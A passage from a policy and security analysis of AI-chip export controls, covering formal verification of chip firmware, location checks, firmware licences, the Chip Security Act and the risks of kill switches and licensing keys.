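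However well designers separate the chips, all of them will run the same boot ROM and licence check. Designers can keep this shared part small so that they can examine it more thoroughly than a whole accelerator. Ideally they would also verify it formally, which means stating mathematically what it must do and having a computer check a proof that it does so for every input the statement covers. Testing can try only some of those inputs.

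Formal verification used to take too much labour for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI has greatly reduced that labour. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

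Each proof covers particular ways of using a library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved test programs would exit normally, without crashing or making a memory error. The proofs cover 239 entry points, where a test program feeds data into a library, and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. They assume a simplified model of a RISC-V computer running Linux.

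These were ordinary software libraries, but much of the method should carry over to chips. The proofs exclude, among other errors, the memory errors that Rohlf expected attackers to look for in firmware. Because Claude worked on compiled code, a mistake by the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) can't undermine the result. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 small processors based on RISC-V, and that Nvidia appears to have already formally verified their security logic.

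### What a proof leaves out

Firmware that accepted every licence would enforce nothing, but it could still pass a proof that it never crashes. Engineers therefore have to specify the right property before they can prove it. For a root of trust, that property includes who may give which commands.

Recent evidence suggests that designers often get this wrong. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for bugs in three open-source projects that supply roots of trust or their firmware: Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Ansari notes that the flexHEG proposal recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra as a basis for the guarantee processor.

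Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors, yet 37 of the new bugs were in the part that runs after start-up. An older bug in the same part, which didn't involve a memory error, let software issue certain restricted commands without the necessary privileges. Of 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, 15 involved missing permissions, faulty identity or signature checks, or values that could change after they were checked but before they were used.

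The 64 bugs vary in seriousness. Some are safeguards missing from the design, which an attacker could exploit only in combination with something else, such as a physical attack. The team could also count a bug without demonstrating an attack on a real chip. But the search probably missed other bugs. Agents using the best model reported found 17 of the 34 known bugs. When the team ran a weaker model five times on the same code, 16 of the 25 issues it found turned up in only one run. A state could afford many more runs.

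A proof that every block stops working at zero can be correct but too narrow, because it does not show that every computation passes through a block. Petrie warns that an owner might rewrite a workload to use only circuits that no block controls, and recommends auditing the chip's layout to make sure that several blocks guard every path.

Most proofs also assume that the processor carries out its instructions correctly, but an attacker can inject a fault that makes it do something else. OpenTitan's programmers therefore repeat important checks. They also represent "true" and "false" with two long numbers that differ in eight binary digits, so that flipping one digit can't turn a refusal into an approval. Engineers could prove that no single skipped instruction would let a false licence through, but covering every combination of faults is impractical. O'Gara and colleagues recommend concentrating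 on the most critical components.

Formal verification also offers no protection against a stolen signing key.

### Different designs within and between generations

If a flaw does get through, variety among the chips limits how many it affects. O'Gara and colleagues suggest making key parts of a chip from reconfigurable logic, whose circuits the manufacturer can rearrange after production. An attack that defeated one arrangement would then work on only a fraction of the chips. If a state held 50,000 accelerators divided equally among four designs, one class break would unlock 12,500. Unlocking them all would take four breaks, which at $100 million each would cost nearly as much as unlocking the chips one by one in the earlier example.

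Reconfigurable logic is slower and larger than fixed circuits. The chips would also share the program that loads the arrangement, so a flaw in it could affect every design. The manufacturer would have to test and verify each design separately, although AI should make the extra proofs cheaper.

Petrie and Aarne propose a similar defence for the guarantee processor. A device could contain three processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and vote on the result. If one had a backdoor, the other two would outvote it. An error in the program itself would still affect all three. A dishonest manufacturer might also use its processor to disable the accelerator.

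New chip generations provide some variety over time. O'Gara and colleagues assume that accelerators last about three years, or that companies move to a new generation every two, and that manufacturers correct known flaws in each new one, so attackers would have to start again. But manufacturers reuse circuits and keys, as AMD did with the key behind EntrySign. Chips may also stay in use for longer where replacements are scarce, as the rising price of five-year-old A100s in China suggests. Even if a new generation corrects the flaw, the break still works on the older chips a state already has.

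### Which choice helps against which break

In the table, "confines" means that the break still works but reaches fewer chips. A dash means little or no help.

| Design choice | Flaw in shared code or circuits | Stolen signing key | Secret or licence copied from one chip | Broken signature algorithm | Attack repeated on each chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent device keys made on the chip | – | – | Prevents other keys from being calculated | – | – |
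| Device keys matched to sales records | – | – | Confines, if the owner still reports | – | Helps only if copied keys show up twice |
| Licence check with no secret on the chip | – | – | Leaves no licensing secret to copy | – | Blocks side-channel attacks on the check |
| Licence for one chip and one random number | – | – | Makes copied licences useless | – | – |
| Separate signing keys per batch | – | Confines, if stored apart | – | – | – |
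| Signing by a quorum | – | Makes a usable theft less likely | – | – | – |
| Thousands of identical blocks | – | – | – | – | Raises the cost greatly |
| Blocks of several designs | Confines | Confines, if keys are stored apart | – | Confines | Raises the cost greatly |
| Enclosure with a PUF key | – | – | Makes extraction harder, but one firmware copy serves all | – | Raises the cost |
| Enclosure that destroys the chip | – | – | Makes extraction harder | – | Raises the cost and ruins more chips |
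| Small, formally verified root of trust | Makes flaws less likely | – | – | – | – |
| Different designs between generations | Confines, if circuits are not reused | Confines, if keys change | – | Confines, if algorithms change | Forces attackers to develop it again |

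## How exposed are the mechanisms now proposed or in use?

Three mechanisms could run on accelerators that companies already own: Nvidia's fleet-monitoring software, location checks that measure how quickly a chip replies, and Petrie's firmware licences for the H100. None of them has an embedded off-switch or a sealed enclosure like flexHEG's, so an attacker who found a flaw in the shared software would have little else to overcome.

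| Mechanism | Same on every chip | Unique to each chip | Cheapest plausible class break | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | The monitoring program and the servers that receive its reports | The device key, if the reports depend on it | An altered program that reports a false location | Yes, if Nvidia's servers start to demand a signature from each chip |
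| Ping-based location check | The firmware that answers challenges, the signature algorithm and the timing servers | The device key | A firmware flaw that lets owners copy device keys without opening the chip | Partly, since an update closes the flaw but copied keys still work |
| Firmware licences on the H100 | The boot ROM, the firmware and two public keys | The device ID, the device key and the record of used licences | A flaw in any signed firmware release the chip still accepts | Only on chips whose owners install the update |

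### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for monitoring how its chips perform across a customer's data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. When the magazine asked about smuggling in October 2026, Nvidia replied that the known diversion was "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic computing power. Epoch AI, however, estimates that diverted chips provide about a third of China's total computing power.

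Nvidia's location monitoring, which a commentary in the Washington Examiner described as "opt-in", is no longer optional for some customers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to adopt Fleet Intelligence (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The software can track their processors for US government audits.

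Neither Bot Mutiny nor Faisal reports what Fleet Intelligence signs or with which key, and the effort needed for a break depends on this. If a program on the customer's server simply sends Nvidia a location, one customer can alter the program and others can run the altered copy. Nvidia could stop this by having its servers require a fresh signature from each GPU. If the GPUs already sign their reports with device keys, a forger needs either stolen keys or a flaw in the firmware.

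A smuggler may not have to forge anything, because accelerators without the software send no reports. Nvidia would notice the missing reports only if it knew how many chips each customer should have. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher on CSET's study of chip tracking, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

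### Ping-based location checks

CSET's September 2026 study compared five kinds of location check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. The geolocation methods included GPS, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks, in which trusted "landmark" servers time the chip's replies. A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria, and that every other method fell short on security. GPS, for example, is easy to fool, and its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

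The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. CSET describes the cost of location checks as feasible but "non-trivial", and recommends using inspections to follow up leads from the pings. It also warns that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

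The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* puts the median error of ping-based checks at about 60 miles and describes this as enough to identify the country almost every time. Half the errors would be larger than that, so the checks would be less reliable near borders. The figure applies only if the chip answering the server is the one the regulator is asking about.

Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key that identifies it. If the regulator matches keys to sales records, a smuggler must extract the key from every chip this way, which is a per-device attack. It becomes a class break if the firmware can read the device key and contains a flaw that lets the owner read it too. The smuggler could then run one program on every chip and load the keys onto equipment in the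 permitted country. If the key sits in a circuit that never reveals it to the firmware, the smuggler must attack each chip in a laboratory. Isolating the key therefore removes the easiest class break, but the manufacturer has to do it when designing the chip.

Such a flaw would be difficult to repair after smugglers had used it. An update would stop further copying, but keys already copied would still produce the same signatures as the originals. Nvidia could not simply replace the H100's keys, because they are fused into the chip. A regulator could stop trusting every chip that had run the flawed firmware, but this would also put lawful owners under suspicion. Inspectors, whose work does not depend on the keys, would then have to find out which chips were really there.

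Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small-scale tests, but this is weak evidence that the method could tell apart 100,000 chips of the same model. The method might also have a class break of its own, because it would use the same test on every chip. If an attacker learned to imitate the results in software, as machine-learning attacks have done with some PUFs, a smuggler could record measurements from each chip before shipping it and use them to answer later challenges.

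### Firmware licences on the H100

Petrie's 2024 paper on firmware licences prioritises attacks that someone could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. The licensing design needs three security features: a check on the firmware's signature, protection against loading old versions, and permanent memory that an attacker can't easily change. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 has all three. The brief also mentions key revocation, so if someone stole Nvidia's firmware signing key, Nvidia might be able to make chips reject it and accept a new one, provided the chips' owners cooperated.

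It is less clear whether the H100 has enough permanent memory to record the licences it has used. Petrie suggests counting them in spare fuses, but there may be only tens or hundreds of these. If each licence used one fuse and the chip had 100 spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years of use. With 30 spare fuses, each licence would have to last about two months, and a smuggled chip could keep running for that long on its last one. The alternative is to tie each licence to a random number from the chip, as Petrie's 2025 design does.

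Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six, with deployment possible within a year. A version with stronger hardware would take two to four years. The first two would be quicker because they use chips already on sale. However, those chips also have genuine firmware with no licence check, and they will accept it until their owners install the update.

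Petrie suggests making the update a legal requirement, or a condition for keeping the warranty or buying more chips. None of these would persuade someone who already owns smuggled H100s to install it. Those chips could keep running the old firmware, so their owners wouldn't need a class break.

Nvidia could load the licensing firmware onto new chips and block older versions at the factory. An attacker would then need a mistake in a signed release, a leaked release without the limit, or one of the two signing keys. Nvidia could correct a flawed release, but an owner with a working bypass would not install the correction.

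Petrie recommends that independent researchers test the design, because manufacturers may care more about keeping costs low and customers happy. Petrie also proposes paying people who find flaws and report them privately, and relaxing export controls on the chips if nobody finds a serious flaw. The payments might attract independent researchers but would be unlikely to exceed what a state would offer. In the earlier example, a class break would save an attacker with 50,000 H100s up to $438 million.

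### What the Chip Security Act would require

Location checks are the closest of these mechanisms to becoming compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 on 26 March 2026 to advance the Chip Security Act, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker who had to agree, gave his approval on 3 December, Faisal reports. As of 4 December, Congress had not published the final text or voted on it.

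The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed defines a chip security mechanism as "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" and then lists examples. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the first example, which is periodic on-site audits. Rehman writes that there are about four options and that the Commerce Department would decide which to use. An earlier text published by the House Select Committee on China had only the general definition, without examples.

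Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a June proposal from the bill's sponsor, begins its definition with the same words and gives four options:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site.
- Periodic statements by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips. (The bill calls these attestations, but a person makes them, not a chip.)
- Ping-based location checks that use secure software or firmware.
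- Any other mechanism that the Commerce Department decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

Neither definition requires resistance to class breaks, so a mechanism could satisfy both even if a single attack would defeat it on every chip. Huizenga's amendment comes closest to distinguishing class breaks from per-device attacks in a later assessment, for which the Commerce Department would have to estimate the expected cost of "at-scale methods" of tampering. The amendment would not require separate estimates of the fixed cost and the cost per chip, though a useful assessment would need both.

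Exporters might also be using a mechanism for a year before the government had to estimate what a mass bypass would cost. If the amendment's timetable became law in December 2026, the Commerce Department would have until December 2027 to require the first mechanisms and until December 2028 to complete the assessment. It could then take until December 2030 to require stronger ones.

Huizenga's amendment also states that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation. That leaves out operating licences and most measures that would make an attacker spend a lot of time or money on each chip. The remaining options are better firmware, well-run servers and accurate records.

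Both versions let the Commerce Department keep a list of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but do not require it to. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that the list should be mandatory. The security case for this is strong, because location checks are far easier to fool without one. CSET also recommends making a single organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

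The reporting rules seem to have weakened between March and June. The committee's version would require companies to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is in an allowed place, including when there is evidence of tampering. Under Huizenga's amendment, the final rule only "may include" this duty. Neither version clearly requires a manufacturer to report a flaw affecting every chip if it has not yet seen anyone exploit the flaw.

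### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says Nvidia told him otherwise in private. According to Bot Mutiny's account of a 12 November 2026 MIT Technology Review article, Foster said the company's representatives "never put anything in writing" but responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

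Foster wants the bill to pass, and no one else has confirmed the conversations, but other evidence supports his claims about the technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software location checks are "technically feasible to develop", and reports that prototypes already run on H100s. Independent experts interviewed for Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it.

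Nvidia can therefore probably build a location check, though the association may be right that nobody has tested one on hundreds of thousands of chips. A prototype that works for a cooperative owner is also poor evidence of how the check would perform against an owner trying to defeat it.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* expresses doubt that location checks would be reliable on a large scale. It compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s with a backdoor that let the government read users' messages. The flaw that AT&T researcher Matt Blaze discovered in the chip in 1994 let users keep the government out, although the paper says it allowed unauthorised access through the backdoor. Each message carried a field that led investigators to the right key, and the receiving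 chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum. A sender could try false fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The method worked on every Clipper chip, so it was a class break of a governance mechanism.

Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the chip could not connect until the licence was verified, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Nvidia met this requirement with firmware alone, the licences would have the same weaknesses as Petrie's 2024 design.

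### Why a breakable check can still hinder smugglers

Many smugglers are traders who rely on shell companies and false paperwork, and they may be unable to defeat a mechanism that a state's engineers could. CSET expects location checks to help by pointing investigators to chips that are in the wrong place and by making smugglers spend money on evasion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added expense would deter some smuggling, but that nobody can know how much.

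A ping-based check would have given the smuggler who moved 2,400 chips from Malaysia to China more trouble than inspectors did, because the chips would have stopped responding from Malaysia soon after they left. If a class break cost $20 million to find, this smuggler would pay about $8,300 per chip, while a state with 50,000 chips would pay $400 per chip.

Cost alone would not always stop a smuggler, however, because $8,300 would be small compared with the markup on a B300 in Shenzhen. The harder parts would be raising $20 million before selling anything, waiting for a search that might fail, and hiring specialists who would not inform on the scheme.

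Smugglers also need their evasion to work almost perfectly, because one suspicious chip can lead investigators to a whole shipment. Suppose a smuggler copies the keys of 2,400 chips one by one, and each copy has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing every check. If failures are independent, the chance that all the copies pass is 9 per cent. A regulator would have to tolerate some failures, because honest owners' chips also break down, but a cluster of failures at one small company would attract attention. A class break avoids most of this risk because the same method works, or fails, on every chip.

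### When somebody distributes the bypass

Smugglers do not need technical skill if somebody else supplies the method. Miners who downloaded NBMiner did not have to understand Nvidia's hash-rate limiter, and at least one team had planned to sell access to an exploit for the Tegra X1. A government that wanted more accelerators could pay to find an exploit and give it to the smugglers who supply its chips. It would not need to charge them, because the computing power it gained would repay its spending.

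A private vendor could probably find enough customers to recover $20 million. At $1,000 per chip, that would take 20,000 chips, about one month of smuggling at the average rate in Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025. The vendor could also sell the method as a service so that customers couldn't copy it. A smuggler would send in the device keys, and the vendor's machines in Malaysia would answer the challenges.

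A widely distributed bypass is easier to discover, so it may not work for long. But repairs take time. AMD sent its customers a fix for EntrySign 83 days after Google reported the flaw. At the average rate Epoch AI estimates, smugglers would move about 53,000 accelerators into China in that time. Some owners would take much longer to install an update.

The effect of the repair depends on the mechanism. If the bypass exploited a mistake in the location servers, correcting that mistake would expose every company that had relied on it, and investigators could stop those companies from buying more chips. The chips already in China would keep working, because a location check doesn't switch them off. If the bypass had removed a licence check, the repair would not reveal who had used it, because those owners would have no reason to contact the regulator again.

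## Could a class break be used to disable lawful owners' chips?

A class break could disable lawful owners' chips if the governance mechanism can stop a chip. Whoever controls the signing key for operating licences can stop every chip that needs one, and a flaw in the mechanism might let an outsider do the same. The attacker could be a hostile state, an extortionist or a government misusing its own system, and the owner is one of the defenders. The danger comes from remote attacks on many chips, since anyone who got into a data centre to disable chips one by one could do as much damage by smashing them. Repairs are easier to deploy than when the owner is the attacker, because owners whose chips have stopped will want to install them.

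Three different things can happen to the keys:

- Someone steals them and frees chips that should be locked.
- Someone who controls them, by theft or by holding office, withholds approval or sends a command that disables chips.
- Someone destroys them, after which nobody can issue a licence and every chip eventually stops.

The effect on lawful owners depends on which key it is.

| What happens to the key | Regulator's licensing key | Manufacturer's firmware key |
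|---|---|---|
| A thief copies it | The thief can license any chip, while lawful owners usually notice nothing | The thief can sign firmware that frees chips or disables them |
| Its holder refuses to sign | Chips stop as their licences expire | Chips keep running without updates |
| Someone destroys every copy | Chips stop as their licences expire, perhaps for good | Chips keep running without updates |

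### How a licensing system could stop lawful chips

In Petrie's 2025 design, a thief with the licensing key can't disable any chips, because a valid licence only adds to a chip's allowance and the regulator still has its own copy of the key. The 2024 firmware design seems vulnerable because its chips accept only licence numbers higher than any they have used. A forged licence with the highest possible number would make a chip refuse every genuine one afterwards. The thief would still have to get that licence to the chip, and designers could prevent the attack by limiting how much the number can increase at once.

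Otherwise, an attacker has to stop the regulator from signing. Ransomware on the regulator's servers or an order from its own government might do this. Petrie presents a general halt as one of the design's uses, in which regulators could delay licences broadly if a new AI system turned out to have very dangerous capabilities. An abusive order would stop the chips in the same way.

Destroying the regulator's private key would be worse. Petrie lists this among the threats to the 2025 design and says it would disable the chips permanently. The public key is wired into the silicon, which makes the licence check harder to evade but also prevents the regulator from switching to a new key pair. If licences lasted just under six days and the regulator issued them evenly, half the chips would stop within about three days and the rest by the end of the sixth. For 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000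 each, the loss would be $3 billion. With the firmware design, the manufacturer could send out an update containing a new public key, and this time the owners would install it.

The thousands of security blocks have a similar drawback, because a fault in just one could spoil the chip's calculations, whereas an attacker must get past most of them to free the chip. If one block in a million failed each year and each chip had 10,000 blocks, about 1 per cent of chips would develop a fault each year, or 500 out of 50,000. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects chipmakers to control this risk as they do for the many other circuits they reuse. A design error that an attacker could trigger remotely would be much more serious than random failures, because every chip would have it.

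### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced accelerator that the United States had allowed back on sale in China about two weeks earlier. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded explanations and documents, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. Yicai's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) reports that the regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information.

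According to the regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature. Both points suggest that somebody could build such a chip, but neither shows that the H20 was one. Nvidia told the Associated Press that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control.

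Despite the denial, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025). China may also have wanted to help its own chipmakers, so it is hard to know how much the suspicion mattered. But a manufacturer could evidently lose customers who wrongly suspect its chips have a kill switch, and would probably lose more if the chips did have one.

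### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded within a week of the summons, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). In Nvidia's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he argues that building kill switches into chips would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He says good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can shut a system down, and that a kill switch creates such a flaw, which the owner can never remove if it is wired into the chip. He compares this to buying a car from a dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake. To show how far the damage could spread, he also lists places where Nvidia's chips are used, including MRI machines and air-traffic radar.

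Reber cites the Clipper chip, a US encryption device with a government backdoor, as a historical example. According to Reber, the chip had fundamental flaws and created centralised vulnerabilities for adversaries to exploit, and the mere existence of the backdoor undermined users' confidence.

The argument about permanence is sound, as the destroyed licensing key shows. The Clipper comparison is weaker, because Matt Blaze's attack let users block government access to their communications. That is better evidence that people can evade a governance mechanism than that outsiders can take one over. The point about centralised vulnerabilities applies better to AI chips, because one licensing key for 100,000 chips is a very attractive target.

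Reber also treats kill switches and secret backdoors as much the same thing. An operating licence could be public, with a design that independent researchers had examined and every buyer knew about. This would answer the complaint about secrecy but would not protect the key. As for the MRI machines, current proposals are mostly about data-centre accelerators, and Huizenga's amendment does not direct the Commerce Department to cover anything else.

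### Does the Chip Security Act forbid kill switches?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that it doesn't want kill switches either, and that the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" them. But under the clause in Huizenga's amendment, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct" the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The department has no duty to require a kill switch, but the clause does not prohibit one. Another clause leaves the department's other enforcement powers under export law unchanged.

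The clause also doesn't prevent a manufacturer from voluntarily building a kill switch, or a later Congress from requiring one. Representative Foster's planned bill would come close to such a requirement by preventing advanced GPUs from connecting without a verified licence.

Critics had some reason to worry, because the original bill would have told the Commerce Department to assess whether chips needed further mechanisms, including ones that could slow a chip down or switch it off, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law. Huizenga's amendment keeps a later assessment of stronger mechanisms, but it would require the department to consider whether each one could introduce new vulnerabilities and to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks. These requirements probably make a compulsory kill switch unlikely in the next few years, though Congress could still change the wording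 in the final text.

### How safe are mechanisms that only report?

The Action Fund also argues that a ping-based location check could not disable a chip, which would keep working normally even after someone moved it to another country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues that a treaty that only verifies what chips are doing would not significantly increase governments' ability to abuse their power, because it gives them no new way to restrict the chips directly.

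If the location servers failed or someone made them give false results, the check itself would not disable lawful owners' existing chips, but the owners might come under suspicion or lose permission to buy more.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). When Nvidia announced the software, it said the program collected read-only data and could not change a GPU's configuration. The software uses a central attestation service and a set of reference records to confirm that each GPU is genuine and unaltered, as Nvidia explains in its introduction to the product. An error in those records could make thousands of lawful chips look altered at once, but Nvidia could correct it on its own servers. If a regulator renewed operating licences only for chips that passed the check,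 the same error would stop those lawful chips from running.

Reporting mechanisms also need updates. The Action Fund considers it an advantage that a location check can be added through a software update, without changing the hardware. But whoever can sign firmware for every chip can also sign harmful firmware, and so could a thief who stole the manufacturer's key.

If Nvidia can add the licences Petrie described in 2024 to H100s it has already sold, it could presumably also sign firmware that disabled those chips, and raise the rollback counter so that owners could not reinstall an earlier version. Nvidia can truthfully say that its chips contain no kill switch, but its firmware key already creates part of the danger that Reber describes.

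A harmful update has to reach the chips, and somebody has to install it. A careful operator will try it on a few machines first, and an isolated data centre may wait for months. Chips that need licences stop by themselves when no new licence arrives, so the attacker doesn't have to deliver anything. A location check that used the existing update system would therefore add little to the risk that owners already face, but a licence requirement would add a new risk. A rule that forced owners to install updates quickly would help to fix class breaks, but it would leave them less time to notice a bad update.

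### Surviving a lost connection

Petrie proposes making licences last for days, so that there is time to restore the connection after a network failure. If that fails, the regulator could send licences by satellite or have someone carry them to the data centre on a storage device.

This should be enough if a cable is cut, but not if the power also fails. Chips with the 2025 design need new licences after every restart, so a storm or attacker that cut off both power and network access would stop them immediately, even if their licences had days left. Backup generators would help, as would a regulator's office near the data centre.

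Chips using the 2024 design could store several unused licences, so an owner who restarted a chip would lose only what was left of the current one. If lawful owners held enough licences for 30 days, the regulator would have that long to recover from a disaster, but anyone who stole or smuggled the chips with their licences could also use them freely for a month.

### How many keyholders should there be?

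A quorum protects the licensing key against theft, but it also affects how easily someone can block licences. Suppose five organisations each hold one key, and a chip accepts a licence signed by any three of them. An attacker must steal three keys to approve licences, or destroy three to block them, since the remaining two would not be enough to sign.

If *n* holders each have one key and a licence needs *m* signatures, an attacker must steal *m* keys to approve licences or destroy *n* − *m* + 1 to block them. With a fixed number of holders, requiring one more signature means the attacker must steal one more key to approve licences but can block them by destroying one fewer.

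The table assumes that each key has a 5 per cent chance of theft and a separate 5 per cent chance of destruction during the chips' life. It also assumes that thefts and losses are independent of one another, which is optimistic.

| Signatures needed | Keys to steal to approve licences | Keys to destroy to block them | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that too few keys survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
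| 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% | 23% |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

Petrie's 2024 paper suggests requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. With five regulators, that means four signatures, so losing two keys would eventually stop every chip. Requiring all five would be too risky, with almost a one-in-four chance of losing the whole fleet. Adding both key holders and required signatures, as in the last row, reduces both risks, but nine organisations would then have to run secure signing services all day.

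Petrie also recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. If each of the five holders kept three copies, an attacker would have to destroy nine copies to block licences under the three-of-five rule, but a thief would need only one copy from each of three holders. If every copy carried the same 5 per cent risks of loss and theft, the chance of losing too many keys to issue licences would fall almost to zero, while the chance of a successful theft would rise from 0.12 per cent to 2.3 per cent. Encrypting the backups makes them less useful to a thief, though the holders must then avoid losing the decryption keys.

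An attacker may not have to destroy anything if the holders refuse to sign. Under the three-of-five rule, a government that could order three holders not to sign could stop every chip. Spreading the holders across several countries would prevent a single government from doing this, but three governments acting together still could.

Firmware needs a separate rule because a thief with enough firmware keys can sign an update that disables chips, while destroying those keys only prevents further updates. Petrie and Aarne's idea of stricter rules for larger firmware changes could be extended to cover licences, so that renewing a licence requires two signatures out of five but changing the firmware requires four. An attacker would then have to destroy four licensing keys or steal four firmware keys to disable lawful chips. However, a thief would need only two licensing keys to free chips from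 the licensing controls.

### Limiting the damage

Designers can also restrict what the keyholders can do. David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEG was to have rules that also limited future rules, so that no later update could remove the owners' protections. The chip would enforce the rules itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of this idea are probably infeasible, technically and politically, in early versions.

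A more modest safeguard is to exempt small groups of chips. *International Security Applications* suggests letting a chip run any computation if it can confirm that it is in a small enough cluster with limited network bandwidth. If such clusters needed no licence, destroying the licensing key would break a large data centre into many small clusters but would not switch it off. Hospitals and university laboratories with a few accelerators might be unaffected. An evader would get the same exemption, and could try to use a few compromised chips to join small clusters together.

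Enclosures that destroy the chip need particular care because no new key or update could restore it. If firmware could set off the capacitors or the nanothermite, a single flaw might let an attacker burn out every accelerator of the same model. Designers could reduce this risk by connecting the trigger only to the tamper sensors, with no path from the firmware. They would then have to prevent anyone from setting off the sensors from outside, for example by overheating a data centre.
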